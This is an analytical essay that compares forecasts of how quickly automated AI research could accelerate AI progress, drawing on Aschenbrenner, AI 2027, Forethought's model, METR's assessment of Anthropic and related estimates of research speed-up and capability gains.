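In the chapter "From AGI to Superintelligence" of *Situational Awareness* (2024), a better-known forecast, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He puts the normal rate at half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute.

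Aschenbrenner's forecast begins with the number of chips that companies might have by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. An eight-hour day at that rate is 48,000 tokens, about a tenth of what Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's workday. Aschenbrenner also expects each AI researcher to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person soon. By his account, leading companies had only a few hundred researchers, so he speaks of a million times more research effort.

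He expects that million-fold increase to raise the pace only tenfold, because experiments would still compete for chips. Under Forethought's formula, a million times as many researchers working at human speed would make software progress 63 times as fast.

To get the tenfold rise, AI researchers would have to get ten times as much out of the same experiment compute as human researchers do. Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He adds that every gain in training efficiency lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. That helps with small experiments, but it may not help if tests have to be run at nearly the scale of the best model, as Whitfill and Wu's second analysis assumes.

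Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling objection. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academic AI researchers should already be contributing more to progress at the leading companies. Academics have far fewer chips, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference strengthens the case that chips are the scarce input.

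Aschenbrenner also argues that a million-fold increase in effort is so much larger than past increases that it should outweigh diminishing returns for several orders of magnitude. It nearly does in Forethought's median run, where software makes 8.9 years of progress in the first year, compared with Aschenbrenner's ten. Both forecasts start from the same normal rate of progress, so the gains are 27,000-fold and 100,000-fold. They differ mainly in confidence. Aschenbrenner thinks a decade of progress in a year "seems conservative", while Forethought gives a 57% chance of three years of overall progress, which is only six years of software progress.

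### The path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a company might get from automated coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the supporting forecast differently from Forethought. They estimated how long human researchers alone would need for each step on fixed hardware, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work, with the speed-up rising during each step.

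| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up at the start and end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months later. This is longer than the sum of the medians for the three steps, which is less than 10 months, because each step has a small chance of taking many years and those chances accumulate. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human research, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecasting group FutureSearch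 gave longer medians for the first two steps, about seven months and one year.

Full automation begins with the superhuman AI researcher, so the part of the path comparable with Forethought's covers 19 + 95 = 114 years of human research in about nine months. These are years of work by a fixed number of people who face ever harder problems, so they can't be converted into a gain at today's rate of progress. At that rate, half an order of magnitude a year, they would give a gain of 57 orders of magnitude, far above any ceiling Forethought considers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the field will have accumulated about 15 years' worth of research by the start of this period, so another 114 years multiplies the total less than ninefold. How much better AI becomes as a result depends on *r*.

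*AI 2027* does not estimate the capability gain in effective compute. Its pace multiplier rises 80-fold between full automation and superintelligence, but this is a change in speed. Forethought estimates that its own model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median path in *AI 2027*.

The later multipliers are the hardest part to believe. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes one way research could become 2,500 times as fast, slightly more than Kokotajlo and Lifland's final value. AI would have to choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and use 1/25 of the computing power per experiment. The article describes any one of these as a remarkable achievement.

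### How the forecast has changed since

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at almost everything, but their median dates were later. They have since revised both the date and the speed.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a slower median rise to superintelligence than *AI 2027*. In the old calculation with Lifland's inputs, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Computing power can keep growing in the new model, so progress can continue even when the software feedback loop weakens. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence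 within one year and a 60% chance within three.

The December model put the arrival of the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model did. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

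In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

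Several methods give similar dates for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

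These are mostly dates for reaching the threshold, and they give little information about how large the gain would be afterwards. But Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

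### The forecasts side by side

The pace multipliers below refer to software or algorithms, except in the third and last rows, which refer to AI progress as a whole.

| Forecast | Pace multiplier | Gain in effective compute | Time | Assumption that matters most | Within 100 to 10,000 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | Not given | Less than 10 times | Not given | Labour can't replace experiments | No, below |
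| Forethought, median inputs | 8, rising to 11 | 27,000 times | 1 year | *r* starts above 1 and falls slowly | Yes from month 5 to month 10, then above |
| Forethought, all runs | 3 or more for overall progress in 57% of runs | 1,000 times or more in 57% of runs | 1 year | The range of *r* | In some runs |
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness | 10 | 100,000 times or more | 1 year or less | AI uses experiment compute 10 times as well | No, above |
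| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 25, rising to 2,000 | Not given | About 9 months | Research taste far beyond the best humans | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues | 1.7 in November 2026 | Not given | 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 | The recent acceleration continues | Unclear |

The forecasts are only partly independent. Forethought used estimates from *AI 2027* for the first jump, and both forecasts draw on the same interviews with five AI researchers. The November update includes a model by Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's simulation. The forecasts' rough agreement on a timescale of about a year is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

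None of these forecasts predicts that AI will improve 100-fold to 10,000-fold and then stop, but Forethought's model can produce something close to that even without a nearby ceiling. With an *r* of 0.7 and the other inputs at their medians, software progress slows to its old pace about a year and a half after full automation, after a 150-fold gain in effective compute. With an *r* of 0.9, this takes a little over two years and the gain is 4,600-fold. The speed-up fades within the 100-fold to 10,000-fold range only if *r* starts between about 0.68 and 0.94, which has a probability of about 15% under Forethought's distribution.

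## What speed-up has been measured so far?

No AI company has reached full automation, so nobody has observed the jump that these forecasts start from. But AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and in November 2026 an outside organisation estimated how much this speeds up one of them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's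 internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to messier work.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

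In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and put the current rise in scores at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the public index rises with training compute, 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute. If the same is true of Anthropic's version of the index, the company's effective compute went from growing about tenfold a year to growing almost 90-fold. That would already be close to a 100-fold gain in a year, though the company's supply of chips was also growing.

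The 1.9 figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

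Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, but one below 2 times (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In a private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July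 models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Few forecasters expected a speed-up of this size so soon. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

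### Did AI cause the speed-up?

A faster rise in scores could have a more ordinary cause than AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, points to an earlier break in the public index. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores began to rise about twice as fast, mainly because OpenAI had started using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor about a year later, perhaps only because Anthropic adopted the same training method later. The best scores are not now rising four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first.

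This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since their earlier progress includes OpenAI's faster period. METR still thinks AI is the main reason that progress remains fast, though most of its grounds for this are in the redacted material. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling came from a new training method and is weak evidence of how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement.

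A single model could also account for much of the rise. Scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no change in pace afterwards. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against an unchanged pace, but dprkay finds that they fit a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before Mythos. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

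### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the speed-up in researchers' labour from the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Training compute hasn't grown faster, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If compute and software each normally supply half of all progress, software has to improve 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

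If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Forethought's formula, it takes 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²) to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same labour gradually achieves less. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times.

Under Forethought's central values, this last correction could be larger. At the old pace, software doubles twice in six months, in Forethought's unit. At 3 times the old pace, it doubles six times, and the four extra doublings make ideas so much harder to find that growth would fall by half. Labour would have to quadruple, from 9 times to 36 times, to maintain the pace. At twice the old pace, there are two extra doublings, and labour would have to rise from 4 times to 8 times. Cotra's 10 is near the bottom of this range of 8 to 36.

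Squaring also magnifies any error in the original measurement. The table applies the same steps to other values in METR's range and does not yet adjust for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Pace of overall progress | Pace of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

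Cotra's figure refers to speed, which she compares to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. With Forethought's penalty for parallel work, Anthropic would need about 46 times as many researchers to match a tenfold increase in speed, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched it.

### What staff report and what they produce

Cotra notes that 10 times is surprisingly close to the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because the calculation could have produced almost any figure from 3 to 36 times, and self-reports have been unreliable.

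In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly decided which programming tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are far better, and the developers had little practice with AI, but people may still misjudge their own speed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions.

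Thomas Kwa, also of METR, looked at what Anthropic's staff produce instead. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that code and other work contribute equally to research, and that AI hasn't helped with the other work. Research output per person then rises by

8^0.5 = 2.8 times.

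This estimate hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. Research output rises 2.7-fold if code is a poor substitute and 2.9-fold if it is a good one. With poor substitution, researchers would spend less time coding as it got easier, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code in 17% of their time. With good substitution, they would spend over 80% of their time coding, and AI would need to make it only 5 times as fast.

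The quality of the code matters more. In METR's trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate ranges from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for the extra lines lowers Kwa's result to 2.1 times. Staff may also write code they would previously have skipped, such as small tools and extra tests. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, research output is 1.6 times as high. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5 times.

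| Period | Basis of the estimate | Speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | METR's trial with open-source developers | About 20% slower |
| Early 2026 | METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's staff survey | About 4 times |
| April to June 2026 | Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code | About 2.5 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Informal reports from Anthropic's staff | About 12 times |
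| October 2026 | Cotra's inference from METR's assessment | About 10 times |

In spring 2026, staff put their speed-up at 1.6 times Kwa's estimate. If they still overestimate by the same factor, their current estimate of 12 implies a true speed-up of about 7.5, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. But Kwa's estimate may be too low, because it leaves out everything AI does besides coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

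### Why a sevenfold faster fall in loss isn't a sevenfold gain

A different kind of evidence comes from the November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt a common measure for shared safety standards, and thought this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

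A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means less uncertainty. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, compared with 0.07 over the previous three years. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

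Like METR's 1.9, the 7.1 is a ratio between two speeds and doesn't measure how much better the models are. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the new rate lowers perplexity by about 14% a year, compared with 2% before. To convert this into effective compute, analysts would need to know how OpenAI's loss falls as it adds compute to a fixed training method.

Pretraining is also only part of how companies build a model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss can therefore stay flat while AI improves a great deal, and the reverse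 may be happening now. METR has found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. In December it suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The old rate may also have been unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and train on chips it had not been able to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, ordinary human research could explain most of the break, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. gw doesn't claim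 to be certain but considers this the leading explanation.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues published their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration two months before METR's assessment. It comes from multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1. The second is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort, *x*. The third comes from the link between the index and training compute, which they estimate at 6.5. Acceleration sustains itself if

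1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1,

so *x* has to be at least 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from the April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working 4 times as fast. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They thought the survey figure was very likely too high, but also that the gain per point was rising.

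METR's finding makes the 9% more believable without moving it much closer to 15%. At 29 points a year, a gain of 9% a point compounds to

1.09^29 = 12 times,

which is exactly what staff now report. A gain of 15% a point would have made them 58 times as productive. The 12 also includes whatever help they were already getting in October 2025, and labour is only one part of research effort, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%.

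The threshold may have fallen, though. If algorithms now improve by 1.5% for each 1% increase in research effort, a gain of 10% per point would be enough to reach it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) goes through the same loop one link at a time. Better AI provides more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, because AI has provided a lot of extra labour after only two years' worth of progress on the index.

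He has changed his mind only slightly about the second link. The rate of progress doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without more chips. If software now improves 3 times as fast, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 is too low, but 0.7, which allows a speed-up of up to 5 times, remains possible. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR's finding also doesn't show whether algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped growing.

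Davidson thinks the third link looks a bit stronger, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve. To anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration, this link would look stronger still, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot. Overall, Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

### Why a speed-up of 2 doesn't predict 100

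A feedback loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to keep accelerating it. At 9% a point, the loop's strength in Cunningham and colleagues' model is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Each 1% of progress from new researchers and chips then leads to another 0.59% through better AI, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.59) = 2.4%.

If the number of researchers and chips keeps growing at its usual rate, progress eventually becomes 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI's help and stays at that pace. This speed-up is well within METR's range. A loop strength of 0.5 would make progress twice as fast.

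By the same formula, a loop strength of 0.9 makes progress 10 times as fast, and 0.99 makes it 100 times as fast. At 1 or above, progress keeps accelerating. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to loop strengths between 0.23 and 0.67 only if the pace has settled. If it is still rising, the loop could be stronger. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the loop to keep getting stronger or to be above the threshold of 1 already.

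Under Forethought's formula, software would improve 100 times as fast only if researchers worked 10,000 times as fast, which is 1,000 times Cotra's estimate for today. Part of the gain expected from full automation has already happened. If software progress is already 2 to 3 times as fast, it would need to speed up about another 3- to 4-fold to reach Forethought's central estimate of 8 times. This calculation ignores the difference between the two starting periods.

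A year of progress at twice the normal pace is enough for a 100-fold gain in effective compute, but that pace depends on new hardware. If Anthropic's supply of chips stopped growing, software improving at 3 times its old pace would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast as normal. A 100-fold gain would then take 16 months, even if ideas got no harder to find.

### What data would give a better estimate?

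Companies already have much of the information that would narrow these estimates. The table lists what Cunningham and colleagues requested, along with the gaps in the evidence above.

| Data | What outsiders know now | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Only uncertain estimates | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Compute used to run AI for research | OpenAI's share grew 100-fold in six months, from an unknown level | How fast research effort is growing |
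| Number of researchers, separate from other staff | Total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year | How much of the growth in effort comes from people |
| Research output with more labour or more chips | Conflicting estimates from indirect data | Whether a shortage of chips will limit the speed-up |
| Research output with older and newer models | Self-reports and counts of code | The gain per point on the index |
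| Efficiency gains at several sizes of model | A few experiments on small models | Whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware |

A company could answer the question about chips directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

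Measuring the gain per point requires a similar comparison, in which some researchers use a new model and others keep the old one. A simpler test would improve Kwa's estimate by having AI systems cut every unnecessary line from samples of code written by people and by AI. The difference in how much they removed would show how far the eightfold increase overstates useful work.

Benchmarks alone will probably become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Repeated measurements of the whole loop would help more than another single score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, arguably the most important empirical task in this field is to estimate the loop's strength, track it over time and work out when it might pass 1.

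## What would a thousandfold gain let AI do?

Most forecasts give only a figure for effective compute, which measures resources and efficiency but not ability. To estimate what a 1,000-fold gain would let AI do, forecasters can look at how much past gains of that size improved AI's abilities. They can also estimate how many more AI systems a company could run, and how fast and skilled each would be.

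### What three years of progress has looked like

At tenfold growth a year, a 1,000-fold gain equals three years of ordinary progress. Forethought points out that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came about three years after GPT-2, and that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after GPT-3.5. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, while GPT-3.5 could hold a useful conversation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that o3 solved about 72% of the problems in a test based on real software projects.

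A 1,000-fold gain only roughly matches three years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 had 100,000 to 1 million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. At that rate of growth, 18- to 32-fold a year, a 1,000-fold gain would equal only 2 to 2.4 years of progress.

Past jumps also relied on new hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026) that he expects four or five years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. He compared five years to the jump from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which he thinks took a little over 1,000 times as much training compute. Repeating that jump on fixed hardware would require software improvements that make up for all of the missing compute.

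These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they don't help much in predicting what a thousandfold gain would let AI do. The earlier models never matched top researchers, and the gain considered here would start from a system that already did.

### How Greenblatt divides the gain

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that after full automation, each tenfold gain from better software would let a company run 3 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast. Each copy would also be about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled, measured by the spread of skill among people in a profession.

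A company could put the whole gain into skill instead. Greenblatt expects a mixture because some work benefits more from extra copies than from extra intelligence, and because smaller, faster models take less time to train.

He assumes the first systems capable of full automation are half a standard deviation below the best human AI researcher. The table applies his figures to gains of different sizes.

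| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Lead over the best human AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 9 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 1,000 times | 27 times | 2 times | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 10,000 times | 81 times | 2.4 times | 4.3 standard deviations |
| 1 million times | 729 times | 3.8 times | 6.7 standard deviations |

Greenblatt works through only the last row, which he rounds to 1,000 times as many copies at 4 times the speed. He estimates the lead at about 6 standard deviations because he assumes AI would start slightly further behind in other fields.

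He starts with 20,000 copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to a million researchers. After a 1,000-fold gain, 540,000 copies would each work about 100 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 53 million researchers. The quantity of labour would rise 53-fold, and the rest of the gain would go into skill.

After a 1,000-fold gain, AI would be about 3 standard deviations better than the best human researcher. In a profession of two million people, that is roughly the gap between the median person and the one ranked about 2,700th. The best person in such a profession is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so the AI would be about 8 above it. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit somewhere between 7 and 9.

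The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain is thin. Greenblatt compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on five exams, including the SAT and the law school admission test. GPT-4 scored 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, or 1.2 on average. He estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which implies 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, with what he thinks was roughly ten times the compute each time. A rough comparison of human brain size with IQ gives 2 to 6 standard deviations, so he raises his estimate a little.

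None of this shows what happens once AI is more skilled than the best humans, and in some fields a large lead may be worth little. Greenblatt expects such a lead to matter in AI research, where the best people seem far more productive than the median. But he acknowledges that returns to skill could diminish sharply just beyond the human range.

Forethought adapts Greenblatt's estimate to its own starting point of 30,000 expert-level AI systems working at 30 times human speed. A millionfold gain would turn these into 30 million systems working at 120 times human speed. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. Greenblatt describes the same lead as only slightly more than the gap between the best and the median person in a profession of two million. The descriptions probably differ because a "median expert" is already well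 above the median of the whole profession.

### Would other abilities improve as much?

Both translations assume that AI improves broadly, but a speed-up in AI research could produce only narrow gains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value.

A loop strength above 1 is enough for algorithms to accelerate, but broad capability accelerates only if

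loop strength + change in the link from algorithms to broad capability > 1.

The link is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithms improve by 1%. Suppose the loop's strength is 1.2, but each 1% improvement in algorithms weakens the link by 0.3%. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, but progress in broad capability slows down because the total, 1.2 minus 0.3, is 0.9, which is below 1. This could happen if companies had plenty of training data for optimising algorithms but too little for other practical work.

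AI's economic effects have so far been small compared with its measured abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could explain much of this, so the survey is only weak evidence that AI's abilities are narrow.

Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kind of AI better than people at tasks where a computer can't check the answers. A company could measure a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute and still have a system that writes excellent code but gives mediocre strategic advice.

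METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, can also be misleading. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of work. Its time horizon is 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises tenfold to 693 hours, but the success rate on an eight-hour task rises only from 92% to 99%. If the system never makes a fatal error, its horizon is infinite. Ord points out that this would just mean it was perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's tests. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and another system might solve much harder problems.

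Greenblatt is more optimistic about how far skills carry over. He told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that companies can train AI on many small research tasks with measurable results. He expects the transfer from these tasks to the rest of AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Once AI has fully automated AI research, he expects it to beat people at every job within about a year. Patel's examples include improving production at a chip factory and outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. Success at those jobs is much harder to check, and the forecast depends on general ability improving along with research skill.

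### A century of progress in a decade

If the skills do carry over, AI could speed up other research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, counting from "parity", when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that the amount of research AI could do is growing 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls tenfold and the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. The paper's conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that there is no software feedback loop.

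| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 1.5 times |
| AI after parity, conservative scenario | 5 times | 10 million times |
| AI after parity, aggressive scenario | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 25-fold growth as 600 times faster than the growth in human research, because an increase of 2,400% is 600 times an increase of 4%. The 25-fold growth is about 82 times faster if growth is measured in doublings.

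### Why 1,000 times the labour brings far less progress

To turn research effort into technology, they use the same type of equation as Forethought does for software:

growth rate of technology = constant × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4.

*S* is total research effort and *A* is the level of technology, measured by productivity across the economy. The exponent of 0.75 is a penalty for working in parallel. If research effort suddenly rose 1,000-fold, technology would at first improve about 178 times as fast (1,000^0.75).

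That pace wouldn't last, because ideas get harder to find. With an exponent of 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by 81% unless research effort rises. The returns to research are 0.75/2.4 = 0.31, far below Forethought's 1.2 for AI software. Even if research effort stayed at 1,000 times its normal path forever, technology would end up at only about 9 times its normal path (1,000^0.31).

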